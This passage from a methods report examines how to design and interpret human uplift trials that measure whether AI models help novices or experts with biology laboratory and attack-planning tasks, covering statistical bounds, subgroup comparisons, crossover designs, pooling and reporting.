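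All six teams had the model, so the exercise did not measure how large the difference between generalists and specialists would have been without it. With so few teams, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five even if all six teams had been equally good. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought they could not have completed it without the model, which is useful evidence but can't replace a comparison with teams working without it.

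A chemistry trial of Mythos 5 compared seven PhD chemists using the model with three controls using only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift. With groups this small, a standard two-sided rank test would be significant only if the chemists with AI scored higher in at least 20 of the 21 possible pairings with a control.

Reports from model testing also differ on who gains most. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may simply miss errors outside their own field. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 performed better for users with more expertise. Both could be true if AI supplies more missing knowledge to beginners but gives better answers to specialists. Whether novices or experts gain more would then depend on the task.

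### An average can hide a group that gains a lot

Even among novices, some people could gain much more from AI than the upper limit on average uplift. In the novice laboratory trial, that one-sided limit was 5.4 points. If one novice in ten gained 54 points and the rest gained nothing, the average would still be 5.4. In general, if AI makes nobody worse, the upper limit on a subgroup's average uplift is the overall limit divided by the subgroup's share of participants.

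A subgroup with such a large gain is unlikely, but one with a smaller gain is plausible. Skilled AI users might gain 20 points while others gain almost nothing. If attackers were more likely than undergraduates to be skilled users, the trial's average would understate the attackers' uplift.

### Neither group can stand in for the other

Luca Righetti, later a co-author of the novice laboratory trial, examined an early case of this problem in 2024 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI had found that o1-preview helped experts plan an attack, and had raised the model's risk rating to "medium". It did not choose "high", which would have required extra safeguards before release, because it judged that the model could not meaningfully help novices with hands-on laboratory work.

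That judgement relied on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti argued that such tests can support it only if they are clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails them. The final model scored 81% on the first test, about correcting laboratory protocols, while experts with internet access scored about 79%. A nearly final version scored 69% on the second, about practical knowledge that papers often omit, but OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison. That version did clearly worse than experts only on the third, about combining pieces of DNA, where it scored 39% and they scored 60%. However, the experts could use specialised software, and the test was probably harder than giving some of the help a novice would need.

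Righetti concluded that the tests left open whether o1-preview was dangerous. The finding of uplift for experts could not settle this either, because novices might gain less than experts if they can't carry out the advice, or more because they have more to learn. OpenAI was developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos at the time. The pilot used the later o1 model, but it had only ten participants and left the size of any uplift just as uncertain.

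After the novice laboratory trial in 2026, some biosecurity commentators argued that expert uplift matters more than novice uplift. Experts can make better use of a model's advice, so they may benefit long before novices do. If developers wait for novices to succeed, the warning may come too late. Some past attackers were also trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

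An expert could do much more damage than a novice. This is missing from the main counterargument, which is that most people who want to cause mass deaths are probably novices because novices are far more numerous.

Both arguments are reasons to test both groups. The claim that experts benefit first is a claim about an interaction, which none of the trials in the table can test. If it is right, a tight upper bound on uplift for experts would also give some reassurance about novices, but a null result among novices would give none about experts.

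### Does the result carry over to later models?

A trial's upper bound applies only to the models its participants used. Four frontier models came out while the novice laboratory trial was running, and developers had released newer ones by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Newer models may not make the mistakes that held participants back. In early tests for the Los Alamos pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could process video and sound kept telling people to press red buttons that did not exist. The problem seemed to go away after the researchers switched to o1 with its "deep research" mode.

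An upper bound on uplift from one model can reasonably carry over to a weaker model. Anthropic reasoned this way about the risk that AI could automate research. It based its conclusions for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on its assessment of a more capable earlier model, but tested Mythos 5 afresh because that model was more capable than its predecessors. For misuse, the newer model has to be weaker at the relevant work, and it must not be easier to use or have better tools.

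For stronger models, Righetti proposes in a post for METR that researchers run large trials about twice a year and use benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to assess the models released in between. Benchmarks take little time, whereas the laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. But the proposal depends on benchmark scores predicting uplift, which they have not yet done reliably. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions about their own specialties, but novices with access to it and other leading models were no more likely to complete the main laboratory sequence than novices without access. Righetti also limits the proposal to decisions that developers can reverse, such as how to safeguard a model they host, because they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

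Comparing separate trials of successive models is also unreliable. In the protocol-writing trials, people averaged more critical failures with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. But the newer model may have been no worse, because its users had three days instead of four to use their 16 hours.

### Do the tasks resemble a real attempt?

In the novice laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the work. Participants' success rates may therefore overstate what novices could achieve alone. But participants also could not message anyone, post questions online or study the tasks outside their four-hour sessions, and an attacker could do all of these.

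These differences affect both arms, so they could make the measured uplift either too high or too low. The more serious problem is that AI may help with steps the trial did not include. If AI made no difference to laboratory work but tripled the chance that the rest of an attack succeeded, it would triple the overall risk, and the trial's null result would still be correct. This is a real possibility, because non-expert teams that used Mythos 5 to plan an attack reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, with the least in acquisition and production. The teams rated the uplift themselves and there was no control group, so their ratings are weak evidence of its size.

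Uplift on a written test does not establish uplift in the laboratory, because, as Anthropic notes, even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out. The novice laboratory trial is valuable because it tested physical work directly, but Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

### Why the novice result should still lower some estimates

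The novice laboratory trial is still informative. Most forecasters had expected a substantial gain, and the trial gave good reason to doubt a common inference from benchmarks, that AI would greatly help beginners in the laboratory. Righetti lists several ways in which trials might underestimate AI, but concludes that the result suggests a lower current risk than most experts had thought from benchmarks alone.

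The result can also reasonably change beliefs about groups the trial did not include. The size of the change depends on how closely related a person thinks the groups' uplifts are. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier Bayesian example had expected experts, like novices, to gain about 15 points, with a standard deviation of 10 for each group. After the trial, the expected gain for novices falls to about 0.7 points. The table shows the updated forecast for experts at different correlations. A correlation of 0 means the forecaster thinks the two uplifts are unrelated, and 1 means the forecaster thinks they rise and fall together.

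| Correlation between the two uplifts | Expected gain for experts | Probability that experts gain more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 points | 69% |
| 0.3 | 11 points | 53% |
| 0.8 | 4 points | 17% |

Someone who had based both forecasts on benchmark scores should use a high correlation between them, because the trial casts doubt on the reasoning behind both. A low correlation is appropriate for someone who thinks the novices failed because they couldn't recognise bad advice, since experts often can. Righetti thinks the trial has lessons for many kinds of threat, partly because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. That supports a correlation above zero, but the trial contains no data on how high it should be. It was therefore reasonable for some forecasters to lower their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, and for others to leave theirs unchanged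 because they were mainly worried about experts or later models.

### Wording for a safety report

A report that relies on the novice laboratory trial could use the first four sentences below. The fifth needs further evidence, and the data do not support the last four.

| Sentence | Support |
|---|---|
| Among 153 novices, 5.2% of those with mid-2025 LLMs and 6.6% of those without completed three core laboratory tasks. | This is the observed result. |
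| The one-sided 95% upper limit on uplift was 5.4 percentage points. The trial did not exclude a doubling of the success rate. | The data support both statements, for these participants, models and tasks. |
| The trial had no positive control, and few people in either arm assembled the DNA, so it may have been unable to show uplift in that task. | This tells readers how far to trust the bound. |
| We expected more uplift than this and have lowered our estimate for novices using similar models. | This is a reasonable judgement if the report gives the earlier estimate and the new one. |
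| Our new model is also unlikely to give novices more than 10 points of uplift. | This needs evidence that the new model is no more helpful with the same work. |
| LLMs do not help novices with laboratory work. | The trial did not show zero uplift, and the results for cell culture point the other way. |
| Prior experience does not affect uplift. | The subgroup test was too imprecise and included no experts. |
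| Experts gain more than novices, because expert trials found uplift and the novice trial did not. | The trials used different tasks, models and scoring. |
| The model does not increase the risk of a biological attack. | The trial covered one group and one part of an attack. |

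## How to design a trial that can answer for each group

A developer that wants to make claims about both novices and experts can test whether uplift in each group is below a set margin, or whether uplift differs between the groups. The first test is usually more useful for decisions about safeguards, because a finding of equal uplift would not show how large the uplift is. It also allows a different margin for each group, such as the 5 points for novices and 25 for experts in the invented threat model.

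They also need fewer people. The table uses a margin of half a standard deviation and 80% power, and assumes AI makes no difference to either group.

| What the trial should show | People in total |
|---|---|
| Uplift in one group is below the margin | 100 |
| Uplift in each of two groups is below the margin | 270 |
| Experts gain at most half a standard deviation more than novices | 400 |
| The two uplifts are within half a standard deviation of each other | 550 |

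The second row needs more than 200 people because both tests have to succeed. A test of the difference is worth running when somebody wants to draw conclusions about experts from results for novices, or to know why AI helps some people more than others.

### Getting more information from each person

Pass/fail outcomes discard information, because someone who nearly succeeds counts the same as someone who never started. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, AI shifts everyone's score by the same small amount, and a share p of people reach the pass mark. A pass/fail outcome then keeps a fraction φ(z)²/(p(1 − p)) of the information in the scores, where z is the pass mark in standard deviations above the average and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. If half the participants pass, the fraction is 64%. If 6.6% pass, as in the control arm of the novice laboratory trial, it is 27%, so a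 pass/fail trial needs almost four times as many people as one that uses the full scores.

Partial progress may not be what matters, though, since AI could help people through the early steps without enabling anyone to finish. The score also has to separate people who made real progress from those who did not. Hong and colleagues note that their milestones came late in each task, which limited how well the milestones could separate the two. When Rodriguez and colleagues rechecked one of the trial's finer steps, about half of the apparent successes disappeared. Researchers should therefore test the scoring on real notebooks beforehand, and still report how many people finished.

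Testing participants before the trial makes it possible to adjust for some of the variation between them. If the test scores have a correlation of r with the final scores, this adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated uplift by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance, as doubling the sample would, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. However, the test takes up participants' time and may teach them something about the task.

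The test must also come before random assignment, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises, so that access to AI cannot affect the results. Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys in the fifth session, after participants had worked in their assigned arms for several days. The delay probably had little effect on answers about past experience, but it would have made a skill test useless as a baseline.

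Giving each person several tasks also helps. If a person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, using m tasks multiplies the variance of their average score by ρ + (1 − ρ)/m. With a correlation of 0.5, four tasks reduce the variance to 63% of its original value and ten tasks to 55%. More tasks can't reduce it below 50%, because the remaining variation is between people.

Part of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used this approach. Ten people without a scientific background did many written tasks over two months, while 47 with a scientific background typically did one longer task each. If each person stays in one arm and the correlation is 0.3, ten people provide at most as much information as 33 people doing one task each, however many tasks the ten do.

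### Letting each person work with and without AI

In a crossover trial, each person does some tasks with AI and others without it, so differences in general ability cancel out. If N people do one task each way, the variance of the estimated uplift is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N, compared with 4σ²/N when half of them have AI and everyone does one task. If the correlation ρ between a person's two scores is 0.5, the crossover trial needs a quarter as many people. This formula assumes that AI helps everyone equally, and the advantage shrinks if it doesn't.

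The same idea works for comparing groups, because researchers can measure each person's own uplift and then compare novices with experts. In simulations in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, varying one factor within each person raised the power to detect interactions by 75% without adding participants, and one-sided tests raised it by 21%.

The risk is carry-over: people who use AI first may remember what they learned and do better on the later task without it. Suppose AI adds 10 points, people keep 40% of that gain on the later task, and half of them use AI first. The measured uplift is then 10 × (1 − 0.4/2) = 8 points. Because carry-over lowers the measured uplift, it makes an upper-bound test easier to pass.

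Researchers can avoid this by having everyone work without AI first. Practice would then increase the measured uplift, although fatigue could still reduce it. In a misuse trial, overestimating uplift is a safer error than underestimating it. Neither order suits a trial like the eight-week laboratory one, because people can't unlearn the skills they gain in the first condition. Crossover designs are better for short written tasks, especially with experts who already know most of the background.

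### Choosing whom to recruit

To find out how uplift changes with experience, researchers can recruit mainly from the extremes. If experience ranges from 0 to 10 years, recruiting half the participants at each end gives three times as much information about a steady change as spreading them evenly over the range. But this design can't show whether uplift peaks in the middle, for instance among graduate students who know enough to use the advice but still need it. Recruiting a third of the participants at 5 years and a third at each end would let researchers check for a peak, while keeping two thirds of the two-ended design's information about a steady change.

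Experts are often too scarce or expensive to recruit as many of them as novices. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers' time cost too much. If testing an expert costs c times as much as testing a novice, the cheapest way to measure the difference in uplift is to recruit √c novices per expert. If an expert costs nine times as much, that is three novices per expert. If the goal is a separate bound on uplift for each group, the margin chosen for each group determines how many people it needs.

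The few available experts should also be split evenly between the arms. If researchers toss a coin for each of 20 experts, there is a 26% chance that one arm gets seven or fewer. An uneven split this size reduces precision only slightly, but the arms may also differ in skill. The 2026 guidelines recommend sorting people by expertise and AI experience, then randomising in small balanced blocks within each category. Hong and colleagues sorted participants only by whether they attended in the morning or the afternoon.

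### Pilots and early stopping

A small pilot can reveal faults in a task, but it gives a poor estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 6.6%, about half of all ten-person pilots will have no successes. Estimating a success rate of 20% to within 10 percentage points takes about 61 people. Hong and colleagues conclude from their trial that realistic estimates may require larger pilots.

They also had to change some pass marks. On the second day they added an easier standard for pipetting, because few people were passing. After the trial, but before learning who was in which arm, they cut the threshold for producing a virus to a fifth of its original value, because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach it reliably.

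A large trial can partly serve as its own pilot. Researchers can check the success rate of both arms combined, without seeing which arm is doing better, and then recruit more people or extend the trial. The plan for the novice laboratory trial implied a combined success rate of about 30%, but the actual rate was 6%. This check would probably have revealed the shortfall before the trial ended. The trial plan should include the rule for responding to the result.

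Sequential trials compare the arms before recruitment ends, so researchers must use a stricter standard of evidence to allow for the extra test. If they run an ordinary upper-bound test halfway and again at the end, the chance of wrongly clearing a model whose uplift equals the margin rises from 5% to about 8%. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common correction, they clear the model halfway only if the estimated uplift is at least 2.37 standard errors below the margin, and at the end only if it is at least 1.68 standard errors below. If the true uplift is zero, a trial planned for 80% power would stop halfway about 27% of the time and use about 12% fewer people on average.

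The saving is modest, but a sequential trial can also stop early when uplift is clearly dangerous, so the developer can act sooner and fewer people see the material. A sequential design works best when participants start a few at a time, as experts often do. Hong and colleagues assigned all 153 novices in a single batch, so they couldn't have stopped halfway through recruitment.

### A worked design for 60 experts

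Suppose a developer can recruit 60 experts and uses the invented margin of 25 percentage points, a rise in the success rate from 40% without AI to 65% with it. Scores on each task have a standard deviation of 20 points, and scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5.

With 30 experts in each arm and a single pass/fail task, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points. For the trial to have an 80% chance of passing an upper-bound test, the margin must be at least 2.49 standard errors, or 31 points. The trial is therefore too small for the 25-point margin.

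Using the full scores lowers the standard error to 5.2 points on the scoring scale, so the trial can probably show that uplift is below 13 points. If AI shifts everyone's score equally, a 13-point shift would raise the success rate from 40% to about 65%, which means the trial is just precise enough to meet the margin.

The developer now gives every expert one task before random assignment and four during the trial. Averaging the four trial tasks multiplies the variance by 0.625. The score on the pre-assignment task has a correlation of 0.63 with that average, so adjusting for it multiplies the variance by another 0.6. Together, these steps reduce the variance to 0.375 of its original value, which is equivalent to testing 160 experts on one task each.

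| Design with 60 experts | Standard error, in points | Upper bound it could show, in points | Success rate at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on one task | 5.2 | 13 | 65% |
| One task, adjusted for an earlier task | 4.5 | 11 | 62% |
| Four tasks, adjusted for an earlier task | 3.2 | 8 | 56% |
| Crossover, two tasks with AI and two without | 1.8 | 4.5 | 49% |

These bounds assume that true uplift is zero. If AI adds 4 points, the four-task design still has an 87% chance of showing that uplift is below the margin, compared with 52% for the one-task design. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, but the result hardly depends on it. Whatever the correlation, the four-task design has at most 40% of the original variance, as long as the earlier task is as closely related to the others as they are to each other.

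The crossover design could reduce the upper bound further, but only if carry-over is small. Unless a pilot has confirmed this, the four-task design is safer. If each task takes half a day, though, the four-task design uses 150 expert-days, compared with 80 for the equivalent trial of 160 experts doing one task each. The extra tasks are worthwhile when experts are hard to find, but not when the main limit is the developer's budget for expert hours.

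Adding 60 novices to the same design would give an equally precise bound on their uplift. But the trial could reliably detect only differences of 12.5 points or more between the groups, so it might still not show which group gained more.

### Pooling several trials

Pooling several small trials can provide a bound that none could provide alone. A hierarchical model, like the one Hong and colleagues used for their five tasks, can also pool groups. It moves each group's estimate towards the average for all groups, and less precise estimates move a larger share of the way. The weight on a group's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + SE²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true uplifts across groups and SE is the standard error of the group's estimate.

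In the original invented trial, novices gained 8 points and experts 14, each with a standard error of 5.7. If τ is 4 points, each group's own result gets a weight of one third, and the estimates move to 10 and 12. This adjustment is reasonable if the groups are that similar, but two groups provide almost no evidence about τ, so the estimates depend largely on the value the researchers assume for it.

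Such shrinkage can hide the group that matters most for a safety decision. Suppose one group gains 26 points while the average across groups is 8. With the same weight, the estimate for that group falls to 14 points, below a margin of 15. Researchers should therefore publish each group's unpooled estimate and upper limit alongside the pooled ones, and show how the result changes with τ.

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate trials. The best kind for comparing groups uses individual participants' records, because researchers can then define "expert" and adjust for AI experience in the same way across all the trials. They estimate the difference in uplift between novices and experts within each trial, then average the results. Suppose a trial has 40 novices and 10 experts, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. That trial can reliably detect a difference in uplift only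 if it is about 40 points or more. Ten such trials combined can reliably detect a difference of about 12.5 points, if the difference is the same in all of them.

This works only if each trial includes both groups. Differences in task and model might make uplift vary between trials with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one trial then tests only novices and another only experts, the difference between their results has a standard error of at least 14 points, even if each trial tests a million people. Including even a few experts in every novice trial, with the same tasks and models, would gradually fix this problem.

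It would also help if several organisations contributed to common task libraries, as the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests a more ambitious form of pooling, in which a regression predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and researchers run human trials mainly as spot checks. But each model tested on people adds only one data point, and with so few points, a regression using several benchmarks could fit past results almost perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

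### What to register and report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* was designed for benchmark tests of AI models, and its advice on human uplift trials is a provisional appendix. Still, several of its benchmark requirements would prevent problems seen in published trials. Developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, when they set those thresholds, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. They should also describe any notable disagreement about how to interpret the results and say how much time they allowed for interpretation before release.

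The 2026 guidelines do cover human trials and contain 33 recommendations. They tell researchers to choose groups in advance, calculate the power to compare them, and say explicitly if it is too low. They also recommend considering equivalence tests when researchers expect little or no effect. Combining the two documents with the needs of an upper-bound test, a plan for a trial of novices and experts should fix:

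- how researchers define each group, and the margin for each;
- one main outcome, with its scoring rules;
- the model versions, the safeguards in place, and what happens if a model changes;
- the upper bound the trial could show in each group, and the assumptions behind that figure;
- the results that would clear the model, trigger safeguards or count as inconclusive;
- any early looks at the data, and the rules for stopping.

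The guidelines recommend tests of interaction instead of separate tests in each group. An interaction test is the right way to show that two groups differ. But showing that uplift in experts is below a margin requires a test among experts, and the trial must be large enough for that test.

The guidelines' strict significance threshold, 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, is harder to accept. It is strict because early false positives could mislead a young field. But a trial with 80% power at the usual threshold would have only 50% at this one, and restoring the power takes 1.7 times as many people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends leniency instead, to avoid missing dangers. A trial can meet both concerns by using a lenient threshold for finding uplift and a strict one for claiming that uplift is below the margin. The guidelines' developers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested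 whether following the guidelines improves research.

A report should give the estimate, the 95% interval and the one-sided upper limit for each group, then the interaction and its interval. The guidelines also suggest a standard sentence that names the population, the task, the comparison and the period. For the 60 invented experts, it might read: "Among PhD biologists doing four written tasks, access to the model, compared with internet access alone, changed average scores by 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8, one-sided upper limit 7)."

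Reports should also say how much people used the AI. The guidelines recommend comparing all participants by assigned arm, then estimating the effect on those who followed their assignment. In the earlier example, 70% of the treatment arm and 10% of the controls used the AI, so dividing the measured 4.2 points by 0.6, the difference in use, gives the true uplift of 7 points. The standard error grows by the same factor, and the method is valid only if being assigned to an arm affects people solely through their use of AI. To get honest answers about use, some researchers let controls admit after the trial, without penalty, that they broke the rules.

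The guidelines call for public data, but chat logs from a misuse trial may contain dangerous advice. STREAM proposes giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also proposes that such institutes store trial plans securely and review them before data collection begins.

### Cost, staff and changing models

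The novice laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 305 people per arm, enough to test a 5-point margin, would cost about $7.6 million. The actual cost should be lower because, as Righetti writes for METR, most of the costs are fixed. For comparison, Righetti estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, a greater obstacle than money.

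A trial that tests three models can use one control arm for all of them, so it needs four arms instead of the six that three separate trials would need. But there may not be enough experts to fill even one extra arm.

Models also change while trials are running. Hong and colleagues gave the whole treatment arm two new models during the last few weeks of their trial. This kept the comparison fair, but it meant that they measured the effect of a changing set of tools. Unannounced changes are more troublesome. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name was the same and the earlier version was no longer available.

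Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version for the length of the trial, although that version might be out of date by the end. Righetti instead suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models appear. Each model would then need controls from the same period, because people's skills and the internet change too.

Larger samples also expose more people to hazardous information. Hong and colleagues limited this risk by using harmless materials and tasks that did not connect into one dangerous procedure. Efficient designs also expose fewer people. The four-task design exposes 30 experts to the AI's advice, compared with 80 in an equally precise one-task trial, although each of the 30 would see more of it.

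Some developers will still find only ten experts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* prioritizes rich description over statistical power, which is sensible with so few people. The developer should then report what happened without claiming an upper bound on uplift, and keep each participant's records in a form that later trials can pool.
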